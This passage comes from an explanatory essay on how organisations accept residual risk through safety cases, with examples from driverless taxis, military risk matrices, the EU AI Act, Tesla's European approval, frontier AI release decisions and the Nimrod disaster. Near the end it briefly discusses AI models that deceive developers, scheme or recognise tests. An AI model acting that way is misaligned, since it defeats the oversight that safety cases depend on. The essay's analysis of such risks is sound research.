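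Britain has chosen the more demanding comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Britain that are safer with these vehicles than without them. In June 2026, the UK government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The government stresses that this standard is higher than the average, because average drivers include people who are impaired, distracted or drunk.

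The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on two other standards, which would require a self-driving vehicle to be "safer than the average human driver" or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In the 2025 call for evidence, some people considered careful and competent driving too low a standard for a machine. The UK government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also wants to match a planned United Nations regulation, which would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and could come into force in early 2027.

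Careful and competent driving has no agreed definition either. The draft describes it with ten principles of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Vehicle authorities elsewhere do something similar. The Dutch authority, for example, is considering a benchmark of a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. The British government expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That seems reasonable for everyday driving, but less so for rare events that an examiner might not think to stage, such as another vehicle knocking a pedestrian into the car's path.

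The draft also partly addresses the pedestrians' objection. Its sixth principle is that the government should consider whether vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The accompanying explanation sets a stricter standard, that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The carmaker's fleet without the camera would fail that standard. Under the principle itself, the carmaker could argue that one extra pedestrian death was proportionate to the 2.7 deaths avoided among people in cars.

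The government cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that self-driving vehicles can reach the standard. Most of that record compares Waymo with ordinary human drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful and competent ones. Under the draft's tenth principle, any human comparison should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", but somebody would still have to collect those drivers' crash rates and mileage.

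The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it for three reasons. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive only after the government has authorised the vehicle. The first reason is strong, because the carmaker would need about 570 million miles without a death, or more than eleven years of driving in the town, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its taxis caused no more deaths than attentive drivers.

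ITS UK, the transport technology association, supports the draft statement in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The government still has time to add them because, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), it plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

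### Capability thresholds for AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models seldom state how much harm they would accept. They usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use these thresholds differently. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta said it would stop a release or even development at some thresholds, while Anthropic and OpenAI linked theirs to increasingly strict safety and security measures.

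Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's abilities before release and doesn't have to guess how many people want to build a weapon. A threshold may be a better trigger for more careful work than a risk estimate that nobody trusts.

As an acceptance criterion, a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk without specifying the probability or severity of harm, and often leave out external conditions such as who the attackers are. In the misuse safety case, tripling the number of very persistent novices doubled the added risk, but a capability threshold would not have detected this because the assistant's abilities did not change. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that ability tests do not reveal, such as discrimination.

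Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster in each of ten independent areas. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 1 in 100 a year, but nobody has considered or accepted that total. Adding up the risks is difficult when some threaten lives and others threaten privacy or public trust, and engineers in other industries struggle with this too. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' frameworks often have no stated method for judging the total.

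Many developers assess only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The baseline may be the internet without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If developers use each other's models as baselines, the whole industry can become more dangerous even though each release adds almost no risk, much as successive medical devices could drift away from the original. A fixed baseline, such as the "no assistant" case that Clymer and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

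The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers have to set criteria for accepting risk and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers did not bring out everything the model can do;
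- the safeguards may work less well than expected, for instance because users get round them.

Suppose a developer's limit is one added attack per century, or 0.01 a year. The misuse example's estimate of 0.003 is well below that. But if the developer allows a factor of two for each of the three kinds of uncertainty, the estimate has to be at most an eighth of the limit, or 0.00125, and the assistant fails. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out such margins. The code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", and it is hard to say how large a margin below "critical" should be.

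### Should the limit be a number?

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets this limit for the whole industry. Engineers can use it to derive a target for each component, as they did with the underwater vehicle's fault tree. Outsiders can also see whether two companies accept the same risk, which Ziosi and colleagues say is difficult with AI companies' current thresholds.

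Numbers can also reveal inconsistent decisions. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths. It argues that government would then do more about some risks and stop spending on others where the benefits do not justify the cost. A town that refused to pay £2 million for the thermal cameras but spent £20 million to prevent one death on its railway would at least have to explain the difference.

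The case against numbers is strongest where the probabilities are guesses. Aviation has long records of component failures, but nobody has a comparable record of novices using AI to attempt mass harm. If an estimate of 0.003 attacks a year could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, as with the cost of copyright failures, the true rate could be anywhere from one every three years to one every 33,000. Comparing 0.003 with a limit of 0.01 would then give a precise answer based on very little evidence. A developer that wanted to release its model could also adjust a few doubtful assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit.

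Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Its suitability for advanced AI is still largely untested.

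A numerical limit can still be useful when the estimate is poor, as long as the developer compares it with the top of the range rather than the middle. In the example, the top of the range is 0.3 attacks a year, thirty times the limit. The developer would not have shown that the assistant was too dangerous, but it could not reasonably release the assistant as it is, because it would not have shown that the risk was acceptable either. It could instead narrow the range, restrict the assistant to vetted users, or remove the dangerous ability, which would make the estimate less important.

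### Accepted or acceptable?

Under the ISO/IEC guide's definition, tolerable risk depends on what people accept, which regulators can investigate. The UK government, for example, commissioned six public workshops on the "careful and competent" standard. Participants moderately supported it, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

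However, people can accept a risk for bad reasons. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability to discuss autonomous robots. A company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology because the people it endangers lack information or have no realistic alternative. Whether the risk is ethically acceptable also depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or compensation.

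Van Lier and colleagues propose that a remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, if its supporters can justify it publicly, and if people can revise the judgement later. For them, a low product of probability and severity is not enough to make a risk "limited". They hold that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that people may tolerate fairly frequent failures that are contained and easy to repair. The chemical plant calculation allows for this in part, because HSE applies a higher disproportion factor where the consequences would be severe. But rejecting every small chance of catastrophe would be unworkable, because it would rule out all chemical plants.

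In the carmaker's town, a referendum might well approve taxis without the thermal camera. Most residents travel by car, and deaths among people in cars would fall by more than three-quarters. People who walk home at night, some of whom cannot afford a taxi, would bear the extra risk. The vote would show that the town accepted the fleet, but it would not justify doubling pedestrian deaths to save £2,000 a car.

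Conversely, the same voters might ban the taxis with the camera after one widely reported death, even though those taxis would cause fewer than half as many deaths as human drivers and leave no group in the table worse off. The ban would give the carmaker good reason to explain itself better and perhaps to wait, but it would not show that the risk was unethical.

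## Who accepts the remaining risk?

Few towns will ever hold a referendum on driverless taxis. Usually a handful of people decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot tell who they are, because organisations merge roles that ought to stay separate. In the carmaker's town there are five:

| Role | Who has it | What can happen if the roles merge |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | The engineers who test the taxis | If they also decide, they can stop testing as soon as the results allow a launch |
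| Reviewing the evidence | Safety assessors from outside the project | If they help write the safety case, they may defend it instead of looking for faults |
| Accepting the risk | A named director of the carmaker, the risk owner | If a committee "endorses" the launch, nobody in particular has to answer for it |
| Permitting the use | The vehicle regulator | If the director treats the permit as the decision, nobody at the company asks whether the taxis should be safer than the legal minimum |
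| Bearing the risk | Passengers, cyclists and pedestrians | If the carmaker treats a booking as consent, it overlooks everyone outside the car |

The assessors can confirm that the evidence supports an estimate of three deaths in ten years, but that doesn't give them the authority to accept those deaths. The regulator can keep the taxis off the road, but if it grants a permit, the director can still decide not to launch them.

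### A higher rank for a higher risk

The US armed forces decide who accepts a risk based on its size. Their system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it in a supplement to its safety rules.

Engineers using the standard put each hazard in one of four categories of severity. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could cost somebody a day's work, and a negligible one would do less than that. The engineers then estimate how likely the harm is over the life of the system. The matrix combines the two, here with the numerical ranges that the standard offers as examples:

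| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

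Slides published in 2012 by NDIA, a US defence industry association, give the rank of the official who can accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Army. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction that applies across the armed forces, now sets the ranks.

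Suppose the owner of the underwater vehicle used this matrix. The vehicle will make 50 missions in its life, and a leak from a damaged pipe would cost more than $10 million, which makes the hazard catastrophic. If the classifier, the sonar and the operator fail independently, there is one leak per 100,000 missions, or a 1 in 2,000 chance over the vehicle's life, which is a serious risk. If murky water makes the classifier and the sonar fail together, the chance rises to about 1 in 110, which is a high risk. Someone a rank higher would therefore have to decide whether to accept the risk if a common cause were discovered.

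Engineers can also move a decision to a lower-ranking official by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. A critical hazard with a lifetime probability of 1 in 500 is rated a serious risk. If the engineers divide it into three hazards of 1 in 1,500 each, all three are rated medium, and the programme manager can accept them without higher approval. A reviewer therefore has to check how the engineers divided the hazards as well as how they scored them. The matrix's "remote" row also covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so a large increase in risk may leave the decision with the same official.

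Under the standard, missing evidence about software counts as a risk in its own right. If software controls dangerous hardware without giving anyone a chance to intervene, and could contribute to a death, the programme must complete the most demanding set of analyses and tests. A manager who wants to skip some of this work must prepare a formal assessment for accepting a high risk, and only the top purchasing official can sign it. AI developers could usefully copy this rule, because it stops a programme from getting an easier decision by testing less.

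### The European AI Act

Civilian law is usually less specific about who makes the decision. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to operate medical devices. Article 9(5) requires them to reduce risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider cannot meet Article 9 with a robustness score alone.

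The provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because Article 9(5) does not name a judge and the duty to manage risk falls on the provider. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider also checks its own compliance before sale. An outside body checks some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already needed an independent assessment. National authorities can later demand the documents and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

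Someone must sign the provider's declaration of conformity and give their name and function. The signatory declares that the system complies with the Act, but does not thereby accept, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it misses a tumour. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Act leaves it unclear who should accept a risk that would remain whatever the provider did.

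The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under the later timetable, the duty to judge residual risk does not yet bind any provider in December 2026.

### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

European law requires an authority to approve a vehicle before it is sold, and a dispute over Tesla shows how much that approval leaves unresolved. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) carries out most driving tasks while the driver watches. According to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. In its statement on the approval, RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver "remains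 responsible and must always remain in control".

RDW, the approval authority, produced part of the evidence for FSD Supervised itself and reviewed the rest before giving permission. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, which RDW compared with data from recent Teslas without it. Tesla collected some of the data, and RDW checked the collection process and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

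RDW has not published the comparison, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. The distance, 1.8 million kilometres, was too short to show much by itself. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one reported injury and 0.01 deaths over that distance. The comparison must therefore rely mainly on more common events, such as hard braking or drivers taking over, and outsiders cannot judge how well those events predict injuries.

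The record since approval is longer. RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The same US rates would imply about 11 injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance, though Dutch roads are safer than American ones. An average fleet would have no deaths 85 per cent of the time, so a record without deaths is weak evidence. A record without injuries would be much stronger evidence, but RDW does not define a "relevant" incident.

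RDW has also weakened its main claim. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In the explanation it published after a parliamentary debate in June, it called the system "at least as safe as" the others.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for evidence that the system adds anything to the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires, and notes that research on similar systems has found no convincing evidence of an added benefit. A new system can be as safe as its rivals and still be no safer than an ordinary new car with an attentive driver.

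The two sides also disagree about what kind of use to assess. RDW says that using the system "correctly" contributes positively to road safety. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) asks what happens over months of ordinary use, as drivers come to trust the system and pay less attention. US accident investigators linked this kind of overreliance to two fatal crashes in March 2026. RDW answers that sensors check the driver's eyes and hands, and that the system eventually locks out drivers who keep looking away. But this monitoring can also fail, and nobody has published how often it does. ETSC has the stronger argument, because a safety case has to cover foreseeable misuse.

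ETSC also objects that US regulators are investigating the American version of Tesla's software for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. RDW has a stronger reply to this objection. It says the European software is different and the two versions are not comparable. But if that is right, the many miles driven with the American version are not evidence that the European version is safe, either.

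ETSC has also pointed to a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it assessed whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. If RDW published the comparison, others could check both claims.

Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that all the EU's member states are due to vote next, on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

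Pressure from other governments has already changed the system. Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the maximum margin by which the car can exceed a speed limit from 50 per cent to 10. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a set of changes including the lower margin in November. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the old setting allowed 75 and the new one allows 55. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 75 has 2.25 times the energy of one at the limit, and a car at 55 has 1.21 times. RDW had accepted the 50 per cent margin in April. The later change suggests that a second group of decision-makers, accountable to different voters, can catch a problem that the first group accepted.

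People who walk or cycle near these cars have had little say. The committee meets in private, and outsiders have no formal opportunity to comment. Its vote also affects future policy, because ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that a vote in favour would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to the international rules for such systems. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) calls it an "unelected committee", but its members represent elected governments, so the lack of published evidence is the more serious problem.

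It is still hard to say who owns the remaining risk. Tesla chose to sell the system, RDW permitted it, and the driver is legally responsible for manoeuvres that the car makes by itself. Of the three, the driver knows the least about how often those manoeuvres go wrong.

### Who can release a frontier model?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly approve their own releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

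Independent checks inside the companies were even rarer. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may do more or less than its policy states.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed with a model that needed stronger safeguards.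 They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Companies often revise these policies and sometimes weaken them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become less specific without a clear justification.

Both policies name a decision-maker, which most policies don't. But the chief executive who accepts the risk is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. In the US military system, a programme manager with a similar conflict has to pass serious risks to somebody more senior. Only the board is senior to a chief executive, so it matters whether the board has to approve a release or may only overturn one. A board that learns of the decision shortly before launch will find it hard to stop the release.

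Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, though what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies an incentive to promise little or make vague promises, because they then have less to violate. A law that also set minimum contents for the frameworks would weaken that incentive.

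### When the state steps in

In 2026 the US government took over part of the release decision. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

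A government can consider dangers that a company has little reason to weigh, and it can stop a release that a chief executive wants. But if a regulator acts case by case and publishes no criterion, others cannot know how much risk it will allow. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence the officials used or which of them made the decision.

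The return of a model also doesn't mean that the government has accepted its risks. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, and officials could be satisfied on both without knowing how often the model gives dangerous medical advice. The company still has to decide whether to accept that risk.

### What the risk owner should sign

A written record makes any of these decisions easier to challenge. The NDIA slides describe a risk acceptance as valid only for a given configuration of the system, way of operating it and environment. If the risk increases, somebody has to accept it again. For the underwater vehicle, with the invented figures for its protections, a sound record might look like this:

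| Entry | What the owner might write |
|---|---|
| Risk | A leak from a damaged pipe: best estimate 1 in 100,000 missions, but possibly 1 in 20,000 |
| Evidence relied on | 10,000 encounters with 50 dangerous misclassifications; the sonar missed one of those 50 objects; operators stopped the vehicle in half of the staged failures |
| Gaps | No sonar tests in murky water; no tests of operators late in a long shift |
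| Conditions | Clear water only; current software; a trained operator on watch |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the software or site changes or the vehicle touches a pipe |
| Name | The operations director, with a signature and date |

The record should list the gaps and the conditions together. The condition about clear water covers the missing sonar tests, but nothing in the record covers tired operators. A director who reads it carefully can either add a limit on shifts or knowingly accept that risk. If the record listed only the evidence, the director might never notice this choice.

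Giving a range for a risk's probability can change who has to sign for the risk. The US matrix classes a leak as a serious risk at the best estimate, but as a high risk at the top of the range, a 1 in 400 chance over 50 missions. An organisation should decide in advance which figure to use, because otherwise an official who wants to keep the decision can choose the lower one.

An expiry date is useful because people rarely revisit a decision that seems to be working. Without one, a director who accepts a risk for a short trial may find the vehicle still operating under that approval five years later. It would also help to record objections, so that if a sonar engineer thinks the clear-water condition is too vague, a later director can learn this before an accident.

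### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A signature on a safety case gives little assurance if the signer doesn't understand the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that signers are now more likely to lack that understanding. Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, but companies now work under time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent document that no human has thought through.

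They propose that the decision-maker complete a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose main claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. It covers four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe;
- the system and its surroundings;
- the decision itself;
- why the decision is framed in that way, for example as "release or delay" and not as "release to whom".

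For each of the four subjects, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. They may rely on experts for some of these gaps, but have to justify doing so.

For the underwater vehicle, an examiner might ask the director how murky water affects the estimated 1 per cent chance of losing the safe distance. A director who understands the most important assumption will see that the sonar may fail along with the camera, rather than just repeat the 1 per cent.

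Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The exercise improved the safety argument and changed the decision. It also showed that such a company would need a safety case for the AI model itself, which frontier developers do not currently give customers. The team devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a director who understands from one who has rehearsed the answers.

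The proposal also cannot deal with a conflict of interest. A chief executive might pass all 20 tests and release a dangerous model anyway to beat a competitor. The tests could still help boards, whose members are often further from the technical work and may not know which questions to ask.

### Accepting risk for other people

The operations director signs off on a risk that falls partly on other people, such as those who fish near the pipe. Similarly, a taxi company accepts risks to pedestrians, and an AI developer may accept risks to people who have never used its product.

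No company could ask everyone to accept the risk. If each pedestrian had a veto, one refusal would keep the taxis off the road even if they would save lives, and human drivers already put pedestrians at risk without asking them. The company also knows its system better than anyone else. These are good reasons to let companies make decisions within limits that the public has set, but not to let them set the limits. It is hard to decide who may speak for the public. Van Lier and colleagues raise the same problem about choosing the values that robots should follow. Not everyone can take part, and those who do may not represent every view.

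One answer is to let a company take the risk and make it pay for the harm. A new EU directive on product liability moves the law in this direction by letting people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, and it helps the injured even though they never agreed to the risk.

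Making a company pay for the deaths it causes does not always give it enough reason to prevent them. Suppose a carmaker has to pay the regulator's value for preventing a death, about £1.3 million, each time one of its taxis kills somebody. If it cared only about money, it would pay that for one extra death rather than spend £2 million on thermal cameras that would prevent it, even though the ALARP test would require it to fit the cameras.

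Liability works even less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million, or 1 per cent of that. The owners would be risking mostly other people's money and lives. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, but insurers' funds are limited too. For harms on this scale, somebody outside the company needs the power to refuse the risk in advance.

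Legal scholar Keiichi Ito argues that the public authorities that approve and supervise autonomous cars should be liable for crashes, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Ito starts from a German legal doctrine of "permitted risk". Society allows cars because it benefits from them, even though it knows that they will kill people, but when a crash happens, the law places almost the whole burden on an individual driver. Ito argues that this makes no sense once software has replaced the driver's judgement. Ito also proposes that manufacturers pay into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear accidents.

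The proposal would put the cost closer to the people who give permission, and injured people would not have to work out which engineer or supplier was at fault. Much would depend on how the authorities set the manufacturers' contributions. The carmaker's fleet would cause three deaths in 500 million miles, and its rival's would cause six in the same distance. At £1,336,800 per death, a flat charge to cover both would be about 1.2 pence a mile, so the safer company would subsidise the more dangerous one. If each company paid for its own record, the charges would be 0.8 and 1.6 pence a mile, but there would be no record to use for a new company or a rare disaster.

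An authority that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to examine applications more carefully. It might also refuse systems that would save lives, because nobody could sue it for the deaths that human drivers went on causing. After a crash, it would have a reason to conclude that the software was not to blame, so Ito's scheme would need an independent crash investigator. ETSC points out that Europe does not have one for these systems.

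## What can make a safety case wrong or out of date?

A director can understand a safety case, sign it and still accept far more risk than it describes. The argument may have been flawed when the director signed it, or it may no longer hold because the system or its users have changed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes the inquiry that followed. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and his team spent about 20 months on it, reading documents going back to the 1930s and interviewing hundreds of witnesses, and published their findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

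Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached an exposed part of a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. Engineers had added the duct and the refuelling equipment at different times and had never properly dealt with the danger of having both.

The safety case was the best chance to find this flaw. Regulations of September 2002 required one for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts, a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. They finished in 2005. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how all three organisations failed to catch the hazard.

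The hazard list included a fire at the duct, but BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including this one. It still gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The project team signed off the work, then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable". QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports.

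Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fleet was small and part of the record dated from before the air force fitted the refuelling equipment in the 1980s. In November 2004, while the team was still at work, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call".

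The government accepted that the problem went beyond one aircraft. In December 2009, it announced a new military aviation authority and changes to how the Ministry of Defence managed airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

The people who wrote the Nimrod case already believed its conclusion. Critics consider this a general weakness of the method, because someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect support and stop when there is enough of it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns of this "motivated reasoning". It also quotes a reply from Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the misuse safety case and expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Writing a case made Clymer consider, for example, failures too rare to appear in tests but common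 enough to occur in use.

Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether anyone is assigned to challenge the argument. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The new name would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

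Independent review is the usual remedy, and the Nimrod safety case nominally had it. To be useful, a reviewer needs the time and skill to check the evidence, access to all of it, and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in software assurance, developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes challenges to a safety case part of the document. For each claim, the authors and reviewers record "defeaters", which are reasons the claim or the reasoning behind it might be false. The authors must then refute each defeater with evidence, change the argument, or list the defeater as a remaining doubt and explain why it is acceptable. The pharmacy's safety case, for instance, relies on the label on the box to stop customers from acting on a wrong dose limit. A defeater would be that some customers move their pills into a weekly dispenser and never see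 the label again. The pharmacy would have to find out how many do this. Anyone who read the Nimrod safety case would have been less likely to overlook an open defeater about fuel reaching the duct than one unclassified hazard among many.

Assurance 2.0 also asks authors to state their confidence separately from the claim. Suppose a safety case claims a failure probability of at most one in 10,000, and its authors are 95 per cent confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the figure could be one in 100. The failure probability that the risk owner should plan for is then

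0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or six times the claimed limit. Most of that comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, so a further test of the system might help less than a further check of the argument. The 95 per cent is itself a judgement, of course, and people who have talked themselves into a conclusion will also overstate their confidence in it.

### Decisions made before release

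Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think safety cases for frontier AI have a weakness that no reviewer could fix at the end of development. The cases argue that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing too dangerous. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. Tests such as firing dead birds into the engine are one step among many.

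For an AI developer, the earlier decisions would include whether to remove text about weapons from the training data and whether to build a model whose written reasoning people cannot follow. Feakins and colleagues also argue that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters who builds it and how. They object to an earlier proposal that treated evidence about a company's organisation and training culture as relevant mainly to weaker systems. Their outline of a safety case covers the hazards of a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model deceiving its developers. For each hazard, they ask for evidence from development, release and the period afterwards.

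The comparison with engines has limits, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance that it breaks, but nobody can calculate how leaving out a set of documents will change what a model does. Developers will therefore have to rely heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods will struggle with frontier AI, and the evidence in their outline comes from published research, not from any developer's records. Still, their criticism is strongest when tests are unreliable. If a model can recognise a test, a record of what it never learned is better evidence than another clean result. Starting early also leaves easier options, since a developer that discovers a hazard the week before release can do little except add a filter or wait.

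Other researchers think the missing part is basic science. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which copies of a model argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. Its safety case needs four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that a good debater is mostly honest, that the model will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The sketch lists research problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. A developer can test the first claim today, but the second is a scientific hypothesis that careful documentation cannot settle.

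*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* estimates how hard it would be to show that a model isn't scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Even if all the available evidence looked favourable, the essay's author might still put the chance of scheming at 3 per cent. To reach an existential risk of 0.25 per cent, the developer would need further evidence that favoured safety by 13 to 1. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show why reassuring tests may leave a developer well short of its target.

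### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

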